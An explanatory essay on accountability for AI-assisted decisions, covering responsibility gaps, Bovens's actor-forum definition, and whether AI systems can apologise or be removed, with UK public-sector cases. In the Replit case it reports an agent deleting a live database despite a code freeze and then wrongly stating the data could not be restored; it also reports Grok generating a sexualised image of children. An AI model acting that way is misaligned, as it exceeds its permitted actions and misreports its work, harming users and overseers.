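# Accountability for AI-Assisted Decisions: Whether AI Systems Can Be Morally Accountable, and How Officers Can Answer for Them

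## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision?

Accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must explain a harmful decision, and who must face the consequences, when an AI system contributed to it. The system may have given advice, drafted the decision, recommended it or carried it out under human supervision. Public offices use AI to select benefit claims for checking, employers use it to rank applicants, and armed forces use it to identify targets. When such a decision goes wrong, people usually want somebody to explain it, apologise and, if the failure was serious, lose their post. A common argument holds that only a human being can do these things, so some organisations have named an officer who answers personally for their AI. Both the argument and the arrangement depend on the words "responsible", "answerable", "accountable" and "liable", which people treat as nearly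 the same in everyday speech.

An invented case helps to distinguish them. A benefits office uses an AI system to compare claimants' records with other data. The system recommends stopping one woman's payments because the data suggest that she has moved abroad. An official reads the recommendation, approves it and goes on to the next one. The woman has not moved. She goes two months without the money and falls behind on her rent.

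### Four words for one mistake

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if others can fairly praise or blame her for it. Having caused the outcome is not enough. The *Moral Responsibility* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody in her place would have expected. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame for it. In the benefits office, the system's recommendation and the official's approval both helped to cause the woman's loss, but that does not settle whether either is to blame.

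Answerability means owing an explanation and a justification, whether or not one is to blame. The head of the office may never have seen the woman's file and still owe her an account of why the money stopped. Liability means being legally required to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, a statute could make the office compensate her without proof that an official was careless. The philosophy chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* separates answerability from liability and adds the condition that whoever demands an answer must be ready to listen to it.

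Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct and another can judge that conduct and impose consequences. The official who approved the recommendation might owe the woman an explanation but be accountable to nobody if no superior, court or auditor ever looks at the case.

Some philosophers use these words differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson uses "accountability" for the kind of moral responsibility that involves making demands on one another and reacting badly when people ignore those demands. David Shoemaker uses "answerability" for responsibility that concerns the judgement behind an act. The institutional sense is more useful for offices and officers because an observer can check whether the relation exists.

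### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the concept of accountability to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition applies more widely. It requires an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

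The actor can be a person or an organisation. In the example, the actor could be the official, the head of the office or the office itself as a public body. The forum is whoever the actor must account to, such as a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The woman's case could come before several forums. A tribunal would ask whether the office acted lawfully, an auditor would ask whether the system saves more than it costs, and members of parliament could ask about almost anything. Forums with different standards can reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

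A British case shows the later steps at work. In 2025 HMRC, the tax office, stopped child benefit for thousands of families after travel data suggested that they had left the country and not come back. HMRC used data matching, not AI, but the mistake was the same as in the invented office. According to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), HMRC removed an early check against payroll records when it extended the scheme after a successful pilot. The scheme wrongly flagged some residents of Northern Ireland who had flown home through airports in the Republic.

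The actor must also have a duty to explain, whether by law or custom, and must give reasons as well as facts. HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, wrote to the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise his department. The head of the benefits office would likewise have to tell her forum what data the system used, what the official checked, and why the office thought that was enough.

Using an AI system can leave an official unable to give adequate reasons for a decision, even when everybody is honest. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a public servant who ranks job applicants with software. She is poorly trained, has little time, and does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. Asked for her reasons, she truthfully replies that the ranking looked like the fairest method available. That answer should not satisfy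 any reasonable listener. An official who says "the system recommended it, and it's usually right" is in much the same position.

The forum must also be able to ask questions, and a case from New Zealand shows why a prepared statement is a poor substitute. The Otago Daily Times, in *Another bungle over benefits*, reported that the social development ministry had wrongly suspended benefits. The immediate cause was a paperwork backlog, though an opposition MP also blamed automated decision-making. In parliament, the minister, Louise Upston, said no when asked whether the policy had wrongfully cut any main benefits. When asked a little later whether processing delays had cut any, she said "Possibly." The ministry apologised and paid people back, but it could not say how many people it had affected because the information sat in individual files. Without that count, it is hard for a forum to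 judge the size of the failure.

The judgement in the HMRC case was unfavourable. MPs called HMRC's approach "cavalier", as the BBC reported in *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, spoke of a "costly error". Marks apologised and brought back the employment checks. HMRC also promised claimants at least a month to prove their entitlement and a further month before it would consider ending payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. By the end of December, HMRC had reinstated payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 people under enquiry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) put the gross savings from those enquiries at an estimated £60 million, compared with the £128 million that HMRC had first assumed for the year.

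Scholars have argued over whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely passing on information, though the forum need not punish anyone. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people their money back, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is also a kind of consequence.

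This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability. The benefits office is being transparent if it publishes its system's error rate on a website. That may help a forum, but no particular forum is examining anyone. If a minister orders the office to use a more cautious setting, the minister is exercising control. The order may well do more good than a hearing would, but nobody has had to justify anything.

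### Control and knowledge

A forum can demand an explanation from anyone it has power over, but blaming that person fairly requires more. Philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over what they did and that they knew, or were at least in a position to know, what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates these conditions with an example set in a gym. John presses a button on the wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

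If John threw away the instruction booklet, or walked past a sign explaining what the button did, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it excuses him only partly or not at all. Likewise, if the office offered the official training on the system's weak points and she skipped it, she can't use her ignorance of them as an excuse. She has a much better case if the office never offered any training.

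An AI system weakens both conditions, control and knowledge. The official controls little beyond her own approval. Other people chose the system, set the confidence level at which it recommends stopping a payment, and decided how many cases she must clear in a day. If her managers expect her to follow the recommendations and leave her no time to look further, she only partly controls even the approval. Her knowledge is also limited, because she sees only a recommendation and perhaps a line of reasons. She may be unable to tell that the system does badly with, say, people who travel often to look after a parent.

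To be accountable for a harm, a person must usually have been able to reasonably foresee it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement about how specific that foresight has to be. Some philosophers hold that John is accountable for Mary's injury only if he realised she might suffer that kind of injury. Others think it is enough that he realised somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the benefits office knows that three in every hundred recommendations are wrong, but not which three. On the strict view, nobody foresaw this woman's loss. On the looser view, the office foresaw it well enough, because it knew the system would cut off someone like her.

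### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who satisfies the two conditions. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual. If a candle burns down the house, the person who lit it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division of blame fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience it gathered after it left the factory. Matthias imagined a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Matthias accepted that statistics can describe how such lifts perform, but he thought they didn't help decide who is responsible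 for a particular error.

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), reached a similar conclusion by considering a war crime. In his example, an aircraft directed by an AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and the more autonomous the system is, the less they could have predicted its choices. The commanding officer ordered its deployment but did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so Sparrow saw no sense in punishing it. A responsibility gap is a situation in which an AI system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being morally responsible, though philosophers dispute whether such situations really arise. The benefits office could be an example if its system had picked up a misleading pattern from past cases, no reasonable test would have revealed it, and the official had no way to notice.

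### Advising, preparing and acting

Matthias and Sparrow mostly had in mind machines that act on their own. Much office AI does less, and the person's share in the decision depends on how much the AI does.

AI is least involved in a decision when it only advises. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for staff to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always make the decision. The official investigates the flagged claims herself, so her control over the outcome is close to what it would be without AI. However, the model determines whom she investigates, and the department keeps some of the selection criteria secret.

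In the hypothetical office, the system prepares the decision and an official signs it. The case is already assembled when she first sees it. She has full formal power to refuse, but the value of that power depends on whether she has the time and information to use it.

At the highest degree of automation, the system acts and a human monitors it. The system would stop the woman's payments itself, while the official watched running totals on a screen and stepped in if something looked odd. Matthias thought a human could not supervise a machine this way if it had better information than the human or worked too fast to follow, as with software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower.

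Responsibility can remain unclear even when a human approves the decision. Sparrow pointed to fighter pilots who make the final decision to fire but rely on an AI to tell them which icons on the display are enemies. If the display is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. A more automated decision is also not necessarily a higher-stakes one. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* gives the example of a risk score that a criminal court only consults, which may deserve more scrutiny than fully automatic translation of company news.

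### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This problem arises without AI, but AI adds to the number of people involved. In the case of the woman's missing payments, they include the engineers who built the system, the manager who bought it, whoever chose its settings, whoever wrote the training course, and the official. Each may have made a small mistake, or done nothing that looked like a mistake at the time.

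Dividing responsibility among several people is a different problem from the responsibility gap, in which even a good inquiry would find nobody responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was also flawed. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them had.

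Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body. It can start at the top and have the chief answer for everyone, as is usual in politics. It can pick any member and hold that person accountable for the whole, which is simple but mostly unjust. Or it can judge each person by what he or she did. Bovens considers this last approach morally the most adequate, but it requires separating individual contributions, which is the difficulty behind the problem of many hands.

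Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observed that leaders who ritually "take responsibility" for a failure typically suffer little for it, and that the search for those who made the mistakes often ends there. He also conceded that individual blame cannot fully account for a big enough disaster, because the harm exceeds the sum of the individuals' faults. He proposed investigating what went wrong, then appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design and get its defects fixed. He admitted the irony of adding more people to a problem caused by having too many involved. But if the overseers neglect their job, everyone will know whom to blame for the neglect, even if many people cause the next failure.

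## Why would accountability need someone who can apologise and be removed?

Thompson's overseers would have something to lose if they neglected the job. Many people think no computer could fill such a role. The best-known statement of this view is a slide from an IBM training course, which reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision".

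The slide supposedly dates from 1979, but the evidence for its origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that a Twitter user first shared the picture in February 2017. The user said that it came from internal IBM training and that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing. That doesn't prove much, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. A Metabunk forum contributor noticed that IBM's own website now quotes the line and credits it to a 1979 training manual, though IBM may have copied that credit from the internet. The slide may well be genuine, but nobody has confirmed who wrote it or what the rest of the course taught.

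### The argument in full

The slide gives no reason why a computer cannot be accountable. The usual reason is that accountability involves apologising and, after a serious failure, losing one's post. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A party can be accountable for a decision only if it can own a wrong (admit it as its own) and bear a loss for it.
2. Office-holders own a wrong by apologising, and they bear a loss for it by losing their office.
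3. Only human beings can apologise or lose an office.
4. Therefore a human being must stand behind every decision.

The opening premise requires more than Bovens's definition of accountability does. Bovens requires an explanation, a judgement and the possibility of consequences, so he would agree that an accountable party must have something to lose, but he doesn't require it to own up to a wrong. An official can deny every charge before a tribunal, lose her job anyway, and still have been accountable. The woman whose benefits stopped would probably feel that something was missing, because nobody had admitted treating her badly. But owning up to a wrong seems to be something we hope accountability will produce, rather than part of accountability itself.

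The numbered argument's conclusion is also weaker than the slide's. If only humans can answer for decisions, it follows that a human must answer for each one, but not that a human must make each one. A computer could stop the woman's payments by itself while a named official answered for the decision. One Metabunk commenter objected to the slide for this reason, arguing that whoever delegates authority to the tool is accountable.

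### What an apology does

Suppose the head of the benefits office writes to the woman to apologise. In a full apology, the head would admit that the woman never moved abroad, so that she no longer has to prove it. The head would also accept that the office was at fault for not checking, express regret for her two months without money, and promise a change, such as phoning every claimant before stopping a payment.

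Only someone with authority to speak for an office can accept fault on its behalf, although almost anyone could supply the facts and a chatbot could write the whole apology letter. A promise to change is also worth little unless the person making it has the power to keep it. This creates a tension between apology and removal, because an official who apologises and then loses her post can't carry out the change she promised.

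According to Saracino's *Sorry for Being Right* (2024), most political philosophers think an apology makes sense only after wrongdoing. For example, Trudy Govier and Wilhelm Verwoerd define political apologies as public moral apologies for serious wrongs, and Charles Griswold adds that the wrongdoer must feel regret and be ready to take responsibility.

Saracino disagrees, arguing that people can owe an apology even when they made the right choice. He imagines someone who rightly diverts a runaway train away from five people and onto a track where it kills one railway worker. If the worker's mother came in tears to ask why her son had to die, Saracino thinks it would be wrong to tell her that there is nothing to apologise for. He argues that people who harm the innocent have a duty to ease that harm if they can do so without undue burden, and that an apology is a suitable way to do it. Justifying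 the choice would only repeat that it was correct, while apologising would recognise that her son's life mattered. Saracino also treats Churchill's decision to bomb German cities in 1940 as justified, which many people would dispute, but he argues that Churchill still owed an apology to the families of the infants who died.

This matters for AI because a carefully run system will still harm some people. If the benefits office had tested its system well and the system made errors less often than the officials it replaced, the head might have done nothing wrong. On the standard view she would owe the woman an explanation but no apology, while on Saracino's view she would owe both, and could honestly add that she would use the system again.

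I find his view plausible for cases like this one, but it has costs. -->

Saracino relies on the fact that nearly everyone accepts the duty, rather than proving that it exists. He also considers the objection that his view would oblige a successful job candidate to apologise to the loser. The argument about AI faces a further difficulty, because someone who apologises without admitting fault does not own a wrong, and the argument requires an apology that does. Such an apology can still acknowledge that the office must answer to the woman. One of Saracino's reviewers suggested that this may be the real point of apologising, and he finds the idea compatible with his own.

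### What removal does

Removing an official penalises her. It also protects the office, because someone who has shown poor judgement no longer makes its decisions. Finally, it keeps officials under the control of the people they serve, mostly through the threat of removal. An official who knows that an elected politician can dismiss her has a reason to do the job as the public wants.

Switching off a faulty system stops it from doing more damage, so protecting the office doesn't require a human. But a penalty works only on someone who minds it, and a threat works only on someone who can foresee it and wants to avoid it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) base their argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* on this difference.

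In their account, one of a bureaucracy's two purposes is to carry out faithfully the laws that elected representatives pass. Officials have their own convictions and interests, so citizens can trust them to apply the law only if something keeps them in line. Rewards and punishments do this because officials want promotion, fear dismissal, and do not want to spend part of a limited life in prison. In return for following the rules, they get secure jobs and carry little blame for the resulting decisions. Responsibility passes up through their superiors to elected politicians, and this works only if the people in the chain respond to penalties.

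The other purpose is stewardship, which means keeping the state stable over the long term. This depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, because some of them will question a bad instruction or blow the whistle. An office that replaced many officials with one AI system could lose that variety.

Engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to incentives, but they can just as easily make it stop responding to them, and an operator can delete its memory of a penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore don't count shutting a system down as holding it responsible, any more than swatting a fly.

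An organisation that treats an AI system as a responsible party creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly think the AI has taken the responsibility. For instance, the benefits office might tell the woman that the system made a mistake and that engineers have corrected it. She might then think the culprit had been dealt with, when no person had answered for anything. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks are avoidable, because they result from decisions about how to design the software and the office around it.

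They propose treating AI as part of an institution's structure, like its hierarchy or its written procedures. An official can cite a procedure to justify a decision, but nobody thinks that the procedure is responsible. Their framework has three requirements:

- **Human lines of accountability.** Someone must answer for every decision that AI affects, and that person needs both room to decide and something to fear. A person with only the second is a moral crumple zone, who absorbs the blame for a system she could not control.
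- **Outputs that people can check.** Staff need not understand how a system works inside. If it marks the disputed points in two documents, they can read the documents and see whether it is right.
- **No damage to either purpose.** An office should use AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor stewardship.

The requirement about checking may be harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They think checking will always be feasible as long as people can read the laws that go into a bureaucracy and the decisions that come out. A phone call could settle whether the woman has moved abroad, but a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud next year is harder to check because there is nothing yet to check it against. The office could learn only how often such predictions fail.

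### The football match that never took place

In 2025 West Midlands Police, a British force, failed to make a very easy check, and its chief constable later apologised and left the job. On 6 November Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Maccabi's fans could not attend because the police had recommended keeping them out, and the city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, had agreed on 16 October.

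After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report. The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023, which never took place. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated at the home secretary's request. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed the match among eight inaccuracies. Another was the police report's claim that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river during disorder at a match in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that the one person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter.

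The false match appeared too late to affect the original decision, though the group's chair had said that the second meeting would consider the issue afresh. Other AI material arrived earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing, traced some claims about Amsterdam in a police letter of 10 October to an AI search.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, appeared before the committee twice. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" for the false match and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, according to the transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told the committee "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had found the match through Google. He told Cooke's inspectors much the same. But another interviewee called the match "an AI hallucination" and told them that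 the force had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee, admitted that Copilot was the source, and apologised. He said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, based on the advice he had received.

The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. Nobody had told him about Copilot before his second appearance, although others in the force had disclosed its use by then. But MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and they thought his failure to find out showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

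The AI error was only part of the failure. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the danger from Maccabi's fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that "ultimate responsibility" lay with the chief constable and that he had lost her confidence, as Westminster Brief records. She could not dismiss him because, as she explained in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026), a 2011 Act had taken that power from home secretaries. The Home Office's *Home Secretary to introduce power to sack chief constables* confirmed that only locally elected police and crime commissioners could dismiss chief constables, and promised a law to restore the minister's power.

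The local commissioner, Simon Foster, did not dismiss Guildford either. On 16 January Guildford retired with immediate effect and blamed a "political and media frenzy", according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*. Foster said Guildford had acted with honour. Three days later, Foster referred him to the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct.

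### What his apology and departure achieved

Guildford's letter to the MPs he had misinformed corrected the record, but only after someone else had told the inspectors about Copilot. Scott Green, the deputy who took over as acting chief constable, met members of the local Jewish community and apologised for the force's approach. Any promise of change also had to come from Green, because Guildford left four days after writing the letter.

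His departure was a mild penalty. The Independent reported that he would probably keep his full pension. Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reported that the force's draft accounts listed £57,800 as compensation for loss of office. The commissioner's office replied that this was the contractual minimum, made up of three months' pay in lieu of notice and unused leave. It added that a commissioner cannot stop a chief constable from retiring.

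Guildford's departure did not show much formal control over him either. The minister wanted him out, but the power to remove him lay with the commissioner, who did not use it. Public questioning probably did contribute to his departure. The Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Home Affairs Select Committee releases report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) suggested that he might still be in his post without the committee's hearings. The Independent's *West Midlands Police chief to retire after Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reported that Foster declined to answer when reporters asked whether the retirement had provided accountability to the public.

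Guildford's departure probably did most to protect the office. On 6 January he had told MPs that he stood by the force's account of events in Amsterdam. A new chief could abandon that account more easily, and Green promised to address each of the committee's recommendations. But Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026) records that Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, told the Commons on 26 February that Birmingham's Jewish community still did not trust the police. She also pointed out that a phone call to the Metropolitan Police, who would have policed a match at West Ham, would have exposed the error.

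Neither the apology nor the retirement explained why nobody made that call. The watchdog, the IOPC, is still investigating. In August 2026 it announced that it had found an indication of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Two other officers are under investigation for less serious misconduct. Disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow.

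### Does it have to be a human?

Organisations apologise too, which is a problem for the premise that only human beings can. West Midlands Police apologised as a force after the committee published its findings (Linnecar and Lithgow, 2026, *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*). Organisations can also bear losses, such as fines, and whole governments have resigned. An organisation can apologise only through people with the authority to speak for it, but those people need not be at fault or bear the loss. Green apologised for a failure that happened under his predecessor, and he gained a promotion. So a human must deliver the apology, but it doesn't follow that one human must both own the wrong and bear the loss.

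Another objection is that a resignation can take the place of fixing what went wrong. Laker, in *When leaders don’t understand AI, public trust is the real casualty*, wrote that arguing over resignations offers "the comfort of blame without the discipline of learning". He thought it more important to ask whether leaders could explain where their organisation uses AI and how it checks the results. In Birmingham, inquiries into the causes continued after Guildford retired, but many failures attract no such inquiries. If the head of the benefits office resigned and nobody looked further, the system would go on making the same mistakes.

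The threat of removal can make mistakes harder to find. Someone in West Midlands Police used Copilot without authorisation, and the chief constable did not hear about it at first. Fear of discipline may be why, though nobody has established this.

The strongest objection is that the argument may need only a party with something to lose, human or not. Schmitz and Bryson nearly concede this when they say that a bureaucracy needs officials who respond to penalties, and that whether AI systems are conscious or feel pain matters little to the question. They exclude AI because people can rewrite it at will, but that depends on how engineers build these systems and could change. If an AI system had lasting aims that nobody could edit, and could lose something it valued, the premise that only humans can bear a loss would need a new defence.

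Schmitz and Bryson would still keep such a system out of government. They argue that people can discipline and cooperate with one another because they have roughly equal power and similar motives, and that a digital system which can grow or change almost instantly would not fit that arrangement. This may be a good reason to keep humans in charge, but it is based on the danger of unequal power rather than on who can apologise or lose a post.

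## Can an AI system apologise, or be removed?

Chatbots often produce apologies, so anyone who has used one may doubt that only human beings can apologise. News outlets have reported some of these apologies as a system admitting to a serious wrong.

### What Replit's agent and Grok produced

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. The agent deleted his project's live database, despite a code freeze, a rule that nothing in the live system should change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its output included "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." Fortune (2025) reported in its headline that the tool had apologised. Tom's Hardware quoted further output stating that the agent had "panicked".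 The output also stated, wrongly, that rolling the database back could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then answered for the company. He called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, as NDTV reported.

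The second case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs on his social network, X. On 28 December 2025, Grok generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. A user later asked it for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) names Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC among the outlets whose headlines said Grok had apologised. Techdirt also reproduces Grok's response to a request for "a defiant non-apology", which dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that critics log off.

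Nobody at xAI had posted either note. The company had said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). On 3 January X's safety team said that it removes illegal content, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and suspends the accounts responsible. It blamed users and did not apologise for Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" (Chan, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, 2026). Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "Literally zero", and that Grok made images only when users asked for them (quoted in Tom's Guide, *I’m not aware of it*). In July xAI sued a user over sexualised deepfakes made with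 Grok (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

Six months before the image scandal, xAI's staff apologised through the same Grok account after Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes their statement, which apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and explained the cause. The wording was no more contrite than that of the December note, but this apology was real because the people who wrote it had authority over Grok and could be held to what they wrote.

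### What a serious apology requires

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbot outputs are at most rote apologies, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. They start from the twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith requires of the weightiest kind of apology. The speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, is actually to blame, and addresses each harm instead of apologising for a smaller one. The speaker also identifies the moral principles at stake, shares the victim's commitment to them, and treats the victim as a moral agent. Finally, the speaker expresses unconditional regret to the victim, commits to reforming and making amends, and has sincere intentions and fitting emotions, such as guilt and sympathy.

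Grok's note nominally met a few of these conditions. It gave the date and the girls' estimated ages and mentioned ethical standards. However, it addressed the "Community" and not the girls, and its only promise was about a review that xAI had not announced.

Smith's list describes an ideal, and many sincere human apologies fall short of it. So the list shows only that chatbots can't make the most meaningful apologies. To show that they can't apologise at all, Magnus and colleagues add an argument about language and another about morality.

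The argument about language is that apologising is an act, like an umpire calling a player out. The speaker needs the standing to do it and an attitude towards her own conduct. A chatbot produces "I" because its training text is full of the word, but repeating other people's first-person sentences does not create first-person beliefs. A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" doesn't conclude that she is angry herself. Some philosophers think that language models have something close to beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and add that even a system with beliefs about the world could lack the belief that it had itself done wrong.

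The moral argument is that an apology repairs a relationship between two parties who recognise each other as moral agents, and commits the one apologising to behave differently. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots cannot make plans or build long relationships, and that many keep nothing from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot does better next time, that isn't because it decided to when it apologised. Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the chatbot made a mistake.

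Grok's two notes seem to confirm this, though a human press officer could also draft a contrite statement and a defiant one on request. The officer's employer would then have to choose one and stand by it, whereas xAI adopted neither of Grok's notes.

Magnus and colleagues argue that if users pretend a chatbot's output is an apology, they learn only about an imaginary speaker. They accept that pretence can be useful when a chatbot states facts. Pretending that it is a witness can help users learn about the world, just as pretending that some stars form a hunter called Orion helps people find their way around the sky. The paper also allows an exception for a system that apologised more strongly for worse errors and refused to apologise when it had made none, because its apologies would carry real information.

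Several of these premises are about chatbots as they were in 2025. The clearest example is the lack of memory, since the paper acknowledges that better versions already carry information between conversations. The paper also says future systems might apologise only for real mistakes, name the principle they broke, and signal credibly that they will avoid the error. Engineers could do all of this without building a machine that has feelings.

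Other premises define what an apology requires, such as standing and a first-person attitude, so they apply to every speaker. They would rule out all machines only if no machine could ever meet them, which the paper does not prove. It asserts that improved systems still won't feel remorse or take responsibility, but its evidence comes from chatbots built on language models. It therefore makes a good case that today's chatbots cannot apologise, but a much weaker one that only human beings ever could.

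### Should developers make machines say sorry?

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, assumes that present robots cannot bear responsibility and asks whether it is permissible for developers and operators to make them apologise. Apologising implies accepting responsibility, so if a robot apologises and no human does, listeners may blame the robot and overlook its developers and operators.

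Kureha expects several harms from this. Nobody commits to fixing the fault. Users may trust a machine that has not improved, as when a hospital robot injures a child and wins back the child's trust by promising to do better. In the long run, human apologies might come to mean less. In experiments, people do assign robots some responsibility, though less than they assign humans. Kureha cites this in answer to the objection that users know the apology is a kind of fiction, as they do when watching a film.

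Kureha would decide case by case whether a robot should apologise, looking at how badly the humans behind it behaved and how far users believe that the robot is to blame. His example of a robot that shouldn't apologise is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that spread hate speech in 2016. Microsoft itself apologised and admitted that it had not tested Tay well enough against malicious users, and Kureha thinks that was right because the company's failure was serious. His example of a harmless apology comes from Erica, an android that says sorry when it fails to catch what someone said. No developer did anything gravely wrong, and the user only has to repeat a sentence. People also accept needless apologies from one another.

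By that test Grok should not have apologised, and some of the coverage supports Kureha's worry. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok was "searching for solutions", based on a post in which the chatbot promised urgent fixes. But officials were not distracted for long. By 6 January Britain's technology secretary had demanded action from X, India had ordered it to review Grok, and French prosecutors had widened an existing investigation of the company. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported that by October Ofcom, the British media regulator, was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. An apology from a machine is more likely to mislead people when no journalist or regulator is watching. If the benefits office's chatbot told the woman it was sorry for stopping her payments, she might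 well take that as the office's final answer.

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reject Kureha's argument in *AI Apology*. They point out that advanced systems may create a responsibility gap, in which case the apology hides no guilty human, and they think users can tell a system's error from its maker's misconduct. But if nobody is responsible, a machine that accepts responsibility is still giving the user false information. Kureha also limited his argument to robots too simple to create such a gap, and he holds that the organisation should answer when no individual can be identified as responsible.

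### What apologies do to trust

Harland and colleagues also reviewed the experiments on AI apologies published between 2020 and 2023. Most found that an apology helps restore users' trust, but the results varied a good deal. In direct comparisons, people trusted a system more after "Sorry, an error occurred" than after "An error occurred". Systems that accepted blame mostly did better than systems that blamed someone else, and outright denial did worse than most alternatives.

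Trust also depended on the kind of explanation. In one experiment, a technical explanation ("my sensor information was unclear") improved trust, a vague one ("something went wrong") made no difference, and a human-sounding one ("I was confused for a moment") did worse than no explanation. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked is of this last kind.

Apologies become less effective if the errors continue. In some experiments, a robot made three errors in ten attempts, and no apology, explanation or promise restored trust to its original level. In another experiment, users became frustrated with a system that promised to improve and then didn't.

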